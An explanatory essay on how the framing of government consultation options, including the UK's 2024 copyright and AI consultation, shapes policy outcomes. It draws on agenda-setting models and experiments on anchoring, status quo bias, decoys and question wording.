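# How the framing of government consultation options shapes AI policy outcomes

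## What a consultation asks and how it leads to a rule

A consultation is a government body's request for views on a policy before it decides. Officials publish a paper that describes a problem and some options for dealing with it, anyone may reply before a closing date, and the government then announces what it will do. The officials and ministers behind the paper choose which options to include and how to describe them, and they often say which one they favour. These choices, made before the public replies, may do much to determine the rule that follows.

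In December 2024, for example, the UK government's consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence offered four options for the law on training AI models with copyright works: leave the law unchanged, require a licence in every case, let developers copy works freely for data mining, or let them copy unless the right holder opts out. The government marked the opt-out as its preferred option. Among people who replied through the online form, 3% supported that option and 88% wanted a licence in every case, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025). By the time the government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers had dropped their preference for the opt-out and postponed any change to copyright law.

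### From a problem to a list of options

Much of the work on policy options happens before a consultation is published. UK officials who prepare regulation follow *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guidance on comparing policy options. They begin by writing a case for change, typically shaped by politicians' priorities. They also describe "business as usual", the outcome they expect if the government does nothing new. Overstating the costs of business as usual makes intervention look better than it is, and understating them makes it look worse. The guidance warns against both.

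Officials then set objectives. Only options that meet them may reach the shortlist, except business as usual, which is always included as a benchmark. The wording of an objective can therefore rule out an option without outsiders ever seeing it. In the copyright case, the Intellectual Property Office's *Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) invited views on proposals for meeting objectives the government had already set, including access for AI developers to high-quality training material.

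Officials then draw up a long list of everything that might work, ideally in workshops with experts and people the policy affects, though the Green Book does not require workshops. They are often tempted to skip the long list and cost only a few favourites. *Options* (2020), by the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), an independent body that checks departments' analysis, gives examples of what officials miss when they do this. One department's consultation on the minimum age for National Lottery games appeared to offer two options, both regulatory, which differed only in scope. On household recycling, the committee wanted to know more about public education and a higher landfill tax as alternatives to new rules.

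Officials cut the long list to a shortlist, usually of about five. The option set is the list of policy choices that the government publishes in a consultation, including "do nothing" where it appears. A landlord who asks tenants to pick one of three colours for the stairwell has given them an option set, and has already decided that the stairwell will be painted. The Green Book's standard shortlist contains business as usual, a minimum option that just meets the objectives, a "preferred way forward", and a more and a less ambitious version of it. Up to three of the five entries are therefore one idea at different strengths, and officials choose that idea before they have costed the alternatives in detail, although the Treasury intends the shortlist to give decision makers a genuine choice.

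A case from 2026 shows how a department narrowed the options before the public could comment on them. The Employment Rights Act 2025 created a right to reasonable notice of shifts and left ministers to fix the details. The department's first attempt failed its check because the RPC (2026) found the options too unclear and undeveloped "to inform an effective consultation". The department then widened its long list and narrowed it again. For directly employed workers, it considered notice periods from less than a week to more than four weeks, and kept one, two, three and four weeks plus "other". It considered limiting the right by earnings or by sector but dropped both ideas. It kept a threshold on weekly hours, set somewhere between 8 and 48, which would cover from 3.3 million to 28.6 million employee jobs depending on the level chosen. It also dropped guidance and voluntary action, reasoning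 that employers who gain from short notice would ignore them.

### The preferred option and the questions

Officials recommend a preferred option, and ministers decide. The preferred option is usually the one with the highest estimated net benefit to society. The RPC comments only on the evidence behind a minister's choice, not on the choice itself. One of its case histories covers a safety code for small fishing vessels that was the preferred option even though its estimated costs were about 3.5 times its benefits. The department defended the code as a way to reduce the risk to life at sea to a tolerable level.

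A preferred option may act as an anchor, meaning a first number or proposal that pulls later judgements towards it. For example, a buyer who sees a used car priced at £9,000 will tend to haggle down from that figure, and would probably have paid less for the same car if the seller had asked for £7,500. Departments can avoid naming a preferred option, as they did in the notice-of-shifts assessment and in an earlier UK consultation on exclusivity clauses in zero-hours contracts. But the end points of a list running from one week to four can also act as anchors.

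Policy officials also write the questions, and their wording risks creating a framing effect, in which people answer differently because a choice is described differently, even though its substance is the same. A petrol station that charges less for cash than for cards can call the difference a cash discount or a card surcharge. Drivers pay the same either way, but many will resent the surcharge more. In a consultation, the same policy might be described as "an exception with safeguards for right holders" or "a duty on right holders to opt out".

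A consultation can properly leave some questions out. The UK government's *Consultation Principles 2018* (2018) tell departments to consult while a policy is at a formative stage and not to ask about issues on which they already hold a final view. Readers therefore cannot tell whether ministers or the law ruled out a missing option, or whether nobody thought of it. Officials sometimes explain an omission, as in the UK government's *Right to guaranteed hours options assessment*, which covers another right in the same employment package. They say they assessed only regulatory options because Parliament had already passed the framework.

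### From replies to a decision

After a government publishes a consultation paper, people decide for themselves whether to reply, so the government only partly controls the mix of respondents, meaning the shares of individuals, firms, trade bodies, campaign groups, academics and others. This mix affects which views the government hears. Governments influence it through the length of the consultation, the form people must fill in and the effort they put into publicity. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares AI consultations by three governments. Individuals sent 74% of the replies in the United States and 36% of the published replies in Australia, while academics sent more than half of the 73 replies in Colombia. Aaronson and Moreno attribute the differences to outreach, consultation design and the public's concerns in each country, but they could not separate these causes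 with only one consultation from each.

Officials then summarise the replies for ministers. Colson and Geeson (2017), in *Better consultations, better evidence*, interviewed eleven UK civil servants, a contractor and ten outside respondents about this process. One or more officials read every reply and log it in a table with a two- or three-line summary. Most of the civil servants in charge of a policy work from the summary without reading all the replies. Points outside the questions have little effect. Identical replies from a campaign add to the count but, according to the interviewees, do not affect the policy, and some teams read the standard text once and set the copies aside. The most influential replies often come from trade associations, which tend to supply evidence with sources and calculations that officials can check. The sample is small and leans heavily towards health and medicines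 policy. Practice also varies. For the copyright consultation, where nearly a third of replies drew on templates, DSIT reports that about 80 officials read and coded the replies by hand, and it published the percentage in favour of each option.

Whoever writes the summary of responses decides what counts as a theme and which evidence to mention individually. Civil servants told Colson and Geeson that drafting and clearing the government's public response takes up some of the time meant for considering what people said.

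Ministers make the decision using the summary and officials' advice, and they can change course. The Department for Transport proposed a ban on tyres aged ten years or more on the front axles of lorries, buses and coaches, along with a similar rule for minibuses. The replies led it to raise its estimate of the annual cost to business from £0.6 million to £5.0 million, and it switched to a different option. The RPC chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't indicate how often such switches happen. But outside respondents interviewed by Colson and Geeson had the impression that proposals often emerged unchanged and that government responses were too general for people to find their own points in them.

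### Calls for evidence, option papers and draft rules

How much the public can still change depends on the form of the consultation. In a call for evidence, the government asks open questions without offering worked-out options, and respondents can dispute the definition of the problem or propose something new. The Cabinet Office's *Seventh UK National Action Plan for Open Government* (2026) began this way, with a request for evidence to inform the plan's first phase. In an option paper, such as the one on copyright, the government has already narrowed the options and asks for views on those that remain. A draft rule comes later still. Respondents can object to the legal text clause by clause, but the government has usually ruled out the main alternatives by then.

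British governments typically consult with an option paper, often after a call for evidence and sometimes followed by draft legislation. Australian governments do something similar with discussion papers. In the United States, the standard form is a draft rule. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency to publish a notice of the rule it proposes and let the public comment before the final rule takes effect, a procedure known as notice and comment. American agencies also issue open requests earlier in the process. One such request, on AI models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, drew the 326 American replies that Aaronson and Moreno counted.

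In the European Union, the Commission commonly issues a call for evidence and a questionnaire before it drafts a law, and it takes feedback again on the proposal it adopts. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then amend that proposal, so the Commission does not decide the final text.

The UK government plans to hold fewer formal consultations. In its *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026), a letter of 7 September, three senior ministers told their colleagues that there is no general duty to consult and that the default is to decide and act. They should consult formally only where statute requires it, where skipping it would be conspicuously unfair, or where ministers see a good case for it. The government's *‘Box-ticking’ consultations scrapped to speed up delivery* puts the number of consultation duties in statute at about 7,000, and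 ministers want to repeal many of them. The news service MLex noted in *UK govt promises to reduce consultations in drive to speed up decisions* (2026) that the change could affect the UK's frequent calls for evidence on AI, data and online safety. The ministers say they want to involve people earlier and more directly instead. If they do, outsiders may gain influence over the long list of options, where it matters a great deal, but the published record of who said what could shrink.

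### The missing comparison case

Suppose a department proposes two weeks' notice of shifts, consults, and then makes a rule that requires two weeks. This could have happened in at least three ways. Respondents and officials may have judged every other figure by its distance from the proposed two weeks. Officials may have anticipated opinion well, having talked to employers and unions beforehand and found the figure that most could accept. Or ministers may have settled on two weeks from the start and consulted only as a formality.

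All three lead to a final rule that resembles the proposal. Interviews by Colson and Geeson show how easily people interpret this result in opposite ways. Civil servants said that early informal contact with those affected makes for better proposals. Outside respondents more often than not saw consultation as a tick-box exercise, largely because they could see no effect. Both groups may have had the same unchanged proposals in mind.

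We don't know what rule the department would have made if it had proposed three weeks. Two comparisons would distinguish between the explanations, one with a different proposal and one with different replies.

| Why the rule matched the proposal | Different proposal, same public opinion | Same proposal, replies nobody expected |
|---|---|---|
| Pull of the proposal | Rule moves with the proposal | Rule stays close to the proposal |
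| Good anticipation of opinion | Rule ends up where opinion is | Rule moves towards the replies |
| Decision already taken | Rule ends up where ministers had decided | Rule stays where ministers had decided |

Changing the proposal shows whether it influences the final rule, because only if it does will the rule follow whatever the department published. This does not show whether a department that keeps its proposal anticipated the replies well or had already made up its mind. Distinguishing those requires replies that surprise the government. Real cases will be mixtures, in which the rule moves part of the way in response to a changed proposal or surprising replies.

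A clean test would require a government to choose its proposals at random, which no minister is likely to accept, so researchers have to look for cases that come close by accident. The employment package contains a possible one. For the right to guaranteed hours, the UK government stated preferences, including an hours threshold somewhere between 8 and 20 a week. For notice of shifts, it offered a range from 8 to 48 and stated no preference. If the first threshold ends up within the preferred range and the second well above that range, that would be weak evidence that stating a preference affects the outcome. It would be weak because the two rights impose different costs on employers. Officials may also have stated a preference on guaranteed hours because they were already surer of the answer there, in which case their confidence would explain both the preference and the final rule. Papers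 from before the launch, such as the long list and the advice to ministers, could show how firm their view was.

Reversals are almost as hard to interpret. Ministers dropped the copyright opt-out after hostile replies and a long argument in Parliament over a data bill, and either might have been enough. Under the new British policy on consultation, ministers who are free to choose will consult on the questions where they think outside views would help, and those questions will differ from the ones they settle alone. A simple comparison of rules made with and without a consultation will therefore partly reflect which questions ministers chose to consult on.

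## Why choosing the options gives power: models from political science

A government's proposal can shape the final rule even if nobody misreads the wording or fixates on a number. Political scientists and economists have shown why with formal models in which people know what they want and choose the best available option. In these models, the agenda setter is the person or body that decides which options are available, and this gives it power over the outcome. Anchoring and the appeal of middle options, which psychologists study in the laboratory, may add to this power, but the models do not assume them.

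### A take-it-or-leave-it proposal

Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) sets out the standard model, which is based on local referendums on public spending. A body such as a school board proposes a budget, and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, they get a fallback budget fixed in advance by law. The board wants to spend as much as it can, and nobody else may put an alternative on the ballot.

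The same reasoning works for a rule that can be more or less strict. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 10 and the current law is at 2. The setter would like 9 but needs the agreement of a voter who would like 5 and judges every rule by its distance from 5. The current law is three steps from 5, so the voter will accept a rule as strict as 8, which is also three steps away. The setter proposes 8 and gets it, leaving the voter no better off than before.

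If the current law is at 0 instead, it is five steps from the voter's ideal, so the voter would accept anything up to 10 and the setter gets its ideal, 9. In general, if the current law q is laxer than the voter's ideal v, the setter gets 2v − q or its own ideal, whichever is lower.

| Current law | Strictest rule the voter accepts | Result if only the setter may propose | Result if anyone may propose |
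|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 (no change) | 5 |

The last column shows the outcome when others can make rival proposals. If the setter proposes 8, somebody can offer 6, which the voter prefers, and somebody else can then offer 5, which no other proposal can beat. The outcome is 5 whatever the starting point. British ministers make much detailed regulation through statutory instruments, which Parliament can approve or reject but, with rare exceptions, cannot amend. A consultation that leads to a statutory instrument is therefore closer to the third column than one that leads to a bill, which Parliament can amend.

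An unattractive "do nothing" option gives the agenda setter more power. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the new one that voters will approve, although the old bridge's condition would not affect the choice of new bridge in a standard cost-benefit analysis. They also found that voters may do better when officials can raise some tax without asking them, because voters can then reject a proposal and still have an acceptable fallback.

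In their model, the law fixes the fall-back and the setter cannot change it. In a consultation, officials write the description of "do nothing" themselves. If they persuade the voter that the current law amounts to a 1 when it is really a 2, the strictest acceptable rule rises from 8 to 9. The Green Book's warning against overstating the costs of business as usual therefore helps prevent officials from gaining bargaining power through exaggeration, as well as preventing errors in the appraisal. But the setter gains just as much when the current law really is bad, so a department with strong bargaining power need not have exaggerated anything.

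Most option papers offer several choices, and the model also applies to them. If the law is at 2 and the list is 7, 8 and 9, the voter picks 7. Adding 10 to the list changes nothing, but adding 5 makes the voter pick 5. The result depends on whether the list includes an option near the middle of opinion, and a long list of variations on the preferred option may not include one.

### When the other side distrusts the choice

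Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter knows exactly what the voter will accept, and that the voter understands the proposal. A setter who doesn't know what the voter will accept can overreach. If the voter's ideal is really 4.5, the most the voter will accept is 7, so a proposal of 8 fails and the law stays at 2. So even a setter who doesn't care about public opinion for its own sake has a reason to ask people what they think before proposing.

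Dropping the second assumption weakens the setter in a different way. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) model a responder who often cannot judge a proposal and has to consider why the proposer chose it. In their example, a policy gives the proposer a gain of x and the responder a gain of 2 − x, where x varies at random around an average of 1. A policy drawn at random benefits both sides 86% of the time, but the proposer will tend to pick the policy with the highest x. With three policies, the highest x averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, which leaves the responder an average gain of about 0.17. With four, it averages about 2.08, so the responder loses on average, and one who can never check the details does better to refuse everything.

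The trap persists even when the responder can sometimes check the proposal. With eight possible policies and a one-in-four chance that the responder understands the proposal, the proposer offers something good for both sides in about 84% of cases, yet only 34% of proposals win approval. Offering a menu can help both sides if it covers enough of the feasible policies, but a narrow menu can make agreement less likely than a single proposal would. Consultation respondents who cannot check the costings behind a government's shortlist are in a similar position, so some of the hostility to a preferred option may come from suspicion about how officials chose it.

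### Issues that never reach the list

An agenda setter can also keep a subject from coming up. In the last row of the table, the current law is at 7. If the setter proposes a bill and anyone may then amend it, the result is 5, which the setter likes less than 7, so the setter does better to propose nothing. *The Political Economy of Law*, by McNollgast (the joint pen name of Matthew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast), describes legislative committees that use their power over bills in this way.

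The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued more broadly in 1962 that studies of power focused too much on open decisions and missed how people confine decision-making to "safe" issues by influencing a community's values, institutions and procedures. They called this non-decision-making. The objectives that officials set before a consultation can also confine it to safe issues.

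It is hard to observe something that did not happen. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, argued that the idea of nondecisions points to neglected areas but is not a useful tool of analysis. He also argued that it confuses covert control, where somebody deliberately keeps an issue out, with bias built into the way institutions work, which requires no deliberate act. Bachrach and Baratz replied in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975) that in a fairly stable society power operates mainly in this second way, through people who shape or reinforce norms, precedents and procedures.

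Debnam's distinction matters for anyone reading an option paper, because a lobbyist's phone call and an official's sense of what is normal can each keep an option off the published list. Yackee's *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012) uses documents from seven US federal agencies to study off-the-record conversations in which lobbyists try to shape a draft rule or keep an item off the agenda. The legal scholars Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski argue that American agencies make many of their most important decisions at this stage, when they are also most open to other courses of action, and that researchers have mostly not examined what happens during it.

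### The order of decisions

When a group chooses among three or more options, the order in which it considers them can decide the result. Suppose a committee of three must choose between a licence for AI developers, a duty to publish safety tests, and no new rule. Member A prefers the licence, then publication, then no rule. Member B prefers no rule, then the licence, then publication, which B thinks brings costs without legal certainty. Member C prefers publication, then no rule, then the licence.

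Two of the three committee members prefer publication to no rule, two prefer the licence to publication, and two prefer no rule to the licence, so each option loses to one of the others in a majority vote. If the committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the chair can choose the outcome by choosing the order of the votes.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
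|---|---|---|---|
| No rule or publication | Publication | Publication or licence | Licence |
| Licence or no rule | No rule | No rule or publication | Publication |
| Publication or licence | Licence | Licence or no rule | No rule |

These members vote for whichever option they like better at each step. If they look ahead instead, the first order in the table no longer produces the licence. Member C sees that a win for publication leads to the licence, so C votes for no rule, which becomes the result. A chair who expects this can still get the licence by using the second order. Member B will then support the licence in the first vote, knowing that no rule would lose to publication in the second.

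Cycles like this arise when policies differ in several respects, such as strictness and coverage. They do not arise on a single scale of strictness if everyone prefers rules closer to their own ideal, because the middle voter's ideal beats everything else. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that when policies differ in several respects, an agenda setter can lead short-sighted voters to almost any outcome through a suitable series of votes. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to very general preferences and found that the series can even end at a policy that everyone likes less than some alternative.

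Later work disagrees about how much of this power survives in practice. *Limits on Agenda Control* (Feld, Grofman and Miller) found that it is much easier to move a group towards the centre of its members' views than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the centre. Earlier research had also found that voters who look ahead constrain the setter. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) found that this constraint largely disappears if the setter can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. Given enough rounds and a final deadline, the setter gets their favourite policy if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. That condition almost always holds when policies differ in three or more respects, so a setter gains by bundling a simple question with others.

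Consultations rarely involve a series of binding votes, so these theorems apply only by analogy. The nearest counterpart is the series of papers a department publishes. A department that issues a call for evidence, then options, then a draft rule can adjust each one in light of responses to the last. It can also decide whether to require licences before it asks who would need one, and some people who supported licensing in principle may dislike the resulting scheme.

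### Replies as information and as warnings

The models fit consultations badly in one respect, because respondents have no vote. In the UK copyright consultation, the government adopted neither the respondents' favourite option nor its own. The "voter" in the models corresponds to someone whose agreement the government needs, such as Parliament, cabinet colleagues or, in the United States, Congress. Replies matter because they help officials predict what a rule will do and how much trouble it will cause.

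*Formalizing the Theory*, a dissertation appendix, sets out a model by the political scientist Brian Libgober that can represent both kinds of information. The policymaker judges a rule by a weighted sum of its own preference and those of everyone who might comment, with each weight reflecting how much the policymaker cares about that party. Suppose an agency prefers 9, a group prefers 5, and each one's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the rule's distance from its preference. If the agency gives its own view three times the weight of the group's, its best choice is the weighted average, 8. The agency might learn from the replies that the group wants 1, which would lower the best choice to 7. Or it might learn that the group has enough support to deserve equal weight, which would also lower the best choice to 7. Somebody who saw only the final rule could not tell whether the agency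 had learned about the policy or about the politics.

The best-known account of consultation as a political warning is McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, which explains why American legislators make agencies follow such slow procedures. Legislators worry that an agency will drift from the deal they struck when they passed the law, and they find drift hard to reverse. Suppose the House wants a rule set at 4, the Senate at 6 and the president at 7, and all three must agree to a new law. The agency can safely set the rule anywhere between 4 and 7, because any correction would make at least one of them worse off. Notice and comment requires the agency to announce its plans and wait, so the groups affected can raise the alarm and politicians can step in while the old rule still stands. McCubbins and colleagues add that legislators design procedures to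 "stack the deck" for the groups the law was meant to favour.

Several studies count against the stronger versions of this theory. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* reports that, among hand-coded comments by firms and interest groups on major financial rules, nearly all simply gave information and few threatened to involve the courts or Congress. Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, studied comments by members of Congress on rules proposed from 2010 to 2022 by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. In its final rules, the commission responded more to better comments, but no more to committee chairs or members of the majority party than to others. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tested the stacked deck directly, using a reform to doctors' fees under Medicare, the US public health insurance programme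 for older people. The agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose income than to the reform's intended beneficiaries.

The Medicare result is hard to reconcile with a stacked deck but fits the idea of an alarm, since people who expect to lose money have the most reason to sound one. The shortage of threats is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a trade association that explains in detail how a rule would close factories has no need to add that its members know their representatives. Still, financial regulators seem to use comments mainly for their content, and legislators' rank seems to matter less than the theory suggests. McNollgast also points out that small, like-minded groups that have already organised for some other purpose are the most likely to be heard, so an alarm is a poor guide to how many people a rule would hurt.

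### Predictions

Together, the models suggest four patterns that evidence from real consultations can confirm or contradict.

1. Final rules fall within the range of the published options or close to it.
2. An option that the government left off the list rarely becomes the rule, even when many respondents ask for it.
3. The worse "do nothing" is for those whose agreement the government needs, the further the rule ends up from the middle of opinion and the closer to what the government wanted.
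4. The first two patterns break down when somebody outside the government has a strong veto, meaning that they prefer the current law to every change on the list, or can write an alternative of their own.

The first two predictions are weak tests of the setter's power, because good anticipation of opinion would produce the same patterns. The third is a stronger test. Romer and Rosenthal note that the fall-back should not affect the result where proposals compete freely, so a result that shifts with the fall-back suggests that somebody controls the agenda. They proposed testing this in Oregon, where the budget that a school district could set without a vote depended on its tax base in 1916. If they were right, districts with a small 1916 base, whose voters faced a very low fall-back, would now spend more.

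Strategic proposals complicate the first prediction. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* notes that agencies may "over-propose", publishing a stricter rule than they want in order to appear responsive when they soften it. An agency that wants 8 might publish 9, receive angry comments and settle on 8. A count of changed rules would record this as a success for the public, and only evidence of what officials wanted before publishing would show otherwise.

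## Experiments on anchors, question wording and sets of options

The formal models assume that people know what they want, and that the wording and numbers in a proposal don't change it. Psychologists and political scientists test this assumption by randomly assigning people to versions of a question that differ only in a number, a word or the list of options. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in the answers almost certainly comes from the version. Experiments can therefore show how people would have answered a different version, a comparison that real consultations lack. But the decisions in these experiments are invented, and most participants make them in a few minutes.

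### Anchors

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the best-known anchoring experiment in 1974. They rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at either 10 or 65, then asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what they thought the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, although everyone could see that the number came from a wheel.

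The anchoring effect has held up well in replications. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Richard Klein, Kate Ratliff and colleagues repeated thirteen psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and ten of them, including anchoring, replicated consistently. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person in the high-anchor group would give a higher answer than about 80% of the low-anchor group. The estimate stays large after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. But the effect varies a great deal between experiments, and it shrinks or disappears when people see a number nearby but aren't asked to compare it with their answer. A figure inside a consultation question should therefore influence answers more than one in an annex.

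Two experiments are closer to policy decisions. One is from Belardinelli's *Systematic deviations from rational decision-making in public administration*, a doctoral thesis written partly with Nicola Bellé and Paola Cantarelli, which reports a set of ten experiments with 600 Italian public employees. Participants imagined running a town's public relations office and set the maximum time for answering residents' emails. Some first considered whether the limit should be higher or lower than 2 working days, and others whether it should be higher or lower than 90. The first group's average answer was 31.8 days and the second's 53.6. Individual answers varied so widely that this gap is only about 0.4 standard deviations, half the average in the meta-analysis.

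Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, asked 188 students to act as a water commissioner dividing a scarce supply between a town and nearby farmers. The students had plenty of data about demand. Each also learned that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet in an earlier drought, depending on the version. The students' average allocations to the town were 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 acre-feet, respectively.

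| Experiment | Low and high anchor | Average or median answers | Share of the gap that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, UN membership | 10 and 65 | 25 and 45 | 36% |
| Belardinelli, email deadline in days | 2 and 90 | 31.8 and 53.6 | 25% |
| Samuelson and Zeckhauser, acre-feet of water | 100,000 and 300,000 | 153,000 and 200,000 | 24% |

If a quarter of the gap between two proposals also carried over to people's answers about how much notice of shifts employers must give, proposing three weeks instead of two would move the average answer by less than two days. If the options were in whole weeks, most people would not change their answer. Proposing four weeks instead of one would move the average by about five days, which could matter.

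A government's figure also differs from a spin of the wheel because it carries information. A department that proposes two weeks has usually talked to employers and estimated costs, so a respondent who moves towards two weeks may be learning something. Tversky and Kahneman used a wheel to rule this out. In a consultation, learning and anchoring move answers in the same direction, so comparing replies to two different proposals would measure only their combined effect.

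Officials can reduce anchoring by thinking of reasons why the anchor might be wrong. *Designing to Debias* (Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 2020) again found anchoring, this time among 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom, and the effect weakened when participants were asked to do this. Identifying the officials most prone to anchoring looks less promising. Röseler (2024) pooled data on individual susceptibility and found that most of the tasks used to measure it are very unreliable.

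### The pull of the current arrangement

Samuelson and Zeckhauser's main experiments, with 486 students, tested whether an option attracts more support when people believe it is already in place. In one version of each question all the options were new, and in the others the researchers described one option as the existing arrangement. One question concerned a national commission that splits its budget between safer cars and safer roads. When all four possible splits were new, 18% of respondents chose to give 70% of the budget to cars. When that was the current split, 52% chose it, and when a different split was current, 16% did.

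Across all their questions, the share choosing an option when it was the status quo was roughly 17 percentage points plus 0.83 times its share in the neutral version. An option that 10% would choose in the neutral version therefore rises to about 25%, while one that 80% would choose rises to about 83%. Unpopular options gain most from being the status quo, and people with strong preferences are the least affected.

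Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, published their plans in advance and repeated four of the questions with two samples of just over 300 Americans each. They found the bias in three of the four, and most strongly in the one on the safety budget. It was largely absent when people chose the colour of a car they had ordered. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a buyer can change the colour just by telling the dealer, whereas the other questions let people imagine that switching would be costly or risky. A change in the law is nearly always costly for somebody, so a consultation respondent who prefers "do nothing" may be reasonable.

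Politicians also tend to favour whichever option is described as current policy. In one experiment in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017), 377 sitting members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel chose between two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% deficit and the other with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. The researchers randomly chose which plan to describe as current policy. According to the study's *Supporting Materials*, 67% of the politicians chose the plan with that label, as did 64% of 4,375 citizens. If the label had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%, however popular either plan was. Among the politicians, support for the 3% plan was 69% when it was described as current policy and 34% when it was described as the alternative.

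Adding attractive alternatives can strengthen this pull. Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir asked family doctors whether they would start a patient on a new drug as well as referring the patient to a specialist. When one drug was available, 53% prescribed no new drug, and when two were available, 72% prescribed none. In Belardinelli's thesis, public employees decided whether to renew a computer contract. The odds that they would stay with the current supplier were 1.78 times higher when staff had found two better suppliers rather than one.

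A second good alternative would never make someone with settled preferences more likely to choose the status quo. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, an extra proposal never helps the current law. The experiments suggest that it sometimes can, and that a consultation paper with three competing reforms might attract more support for "do nothing" than a paper with one, because people find it hard to choose among the three.

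Samuelson and Zeckhauser also tell a story that resembles a real consultation. The West German government had to move a small town to make way for a mine, and offered to rebuild it in a similar valley nearby. Planners suggested scores of layouts, but the townspeople chose one very like the winding streets they already had. They may have been attached to those streets for good reasons, which examples from outside the laboratory usually cannot rule out.

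### Middle options and decoys

Itamar Simonson found in 1989 that an option tends to gain support when it becomes the middle one, which is known as the compromise effect. Adding an option that nobody wants can therefore change what people choose, although it changes nothing in the formal models. Simonson and Tversky gave the best-known example in 1992. People split evenly between two cameras priced at about $170 and $240. When the researchers added a third at about $470, the shares became 22%, 57% and 21%, from cheapest to most expensive. The middle camera's share rose although it had gained a competitor, which cannot happen if everyone picks from a fixed ranking.

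The Green Book's standard shortlist puts the "preferred way forward" between a less ambitious version and a more ambitious one. This is a sensible way to test how far a policy should go, but it also puts the option officials already favour in the middle, where the compromise effect would help it. A department could strengthen the effect by making the ambitious version more extreme.

Suppose a department prefers a reporting duty that covers 500 firms and costs £10 million, and the rival option is a voluntary code that covers 100 firms and costs £1 million. The department adds a decoy, another reporting duty that costs £10 million but covers only 300 firms. Nobody should choose the decoy, because the preferred duty covers more firms at the same cost. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found in 1982 that adding such an option draws people towards the one that beats it.

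Belardinelli and colleagues used newspaper subscriptions to test whether adding an inferior option changed the choices of Italian public employees. All of them could choose web access for €59 or web and print for €125, and about half were also offered print only for the same €125. The odds of choosing web and print were 1.59 times higher in the group that saw the print-only offer.

Later researchers have questioned how often decoys work outside such tasks. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found the effect when they described products by a few numbers, but mostly not when people saw pictures or could try the products. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that decoys should not be expected to work on people who already have firm preferences or who do not notice that one option beats another. Option papers describe policies in numbers, often in a summary table, which makes a decoy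 more likely to work. But policies differ in many respects, so an option that is worse than another in every way is rare, and readers may not spot it.

Neither effect won the British government much support for its preferred option on copyright, the opt-out. The opt-out was a compromise between the other two reforms on the list, but people who used the online form overwhelmingly rejected it, and most of them had evidently made up their minds before reading the consultation paper.

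### Wording and order

In a 1941 experiment, Donald Rugg compared answers to two questions about public speeches against democracy. Among people with an opinion, 54% said that the United States should forbid them and 75% said that it should not allow them. The two answers mean the same thing, but people were much less willing to forbid the speeches. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the comparison in the 1970s and again found a gap of around twenty points. The effect was also among the ten that replicated in Klein and colleagues' project. If a consultation on AI training asked whether the law should allow copying without a licence, opposition would look stronger than if it asked whether the law should forbid it.

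Schuman and Presser also studied questions that ask people whether they agree with a statement. About 60% of Americans in one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of another group agreed with the reverse statement, that social conditions are more to blame. Some people agree with whatever they read, particularly if they have no firm view. Schuman and Presser recommended asking people to choose between the two positions instead. Consultation papers often ask whether respondents agree with the government's proposal, as the UK copyright paper did before it asked which option they preferred.

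The order of the answers also matters. In 1987 Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin showed people a card with thirteen qualities that a child might have and asked them to pick the three most desirable. People were more likely to pick a quality when it came near the top of the card, and the tendency was stronger among those with less education. Krosnick and Alwin attributed this to people no longer looking once they have found a few satisfactory answers. When an interviewer reads the list aloud, people tend to favor the last answers instead, because they remember them better.

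An earlier question can change the meaning of a later one. In 1948, 37% of Americans said the United States should let in reporters from communist countries when interviewers asked this first, compared with 73% when interviewers had just asked whether communist countries should let in American reporters. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found 55% and 75%. Asking about the benefits of AI investment immediately before asking about exceptions to copyright might have a similar effect in a consultation.

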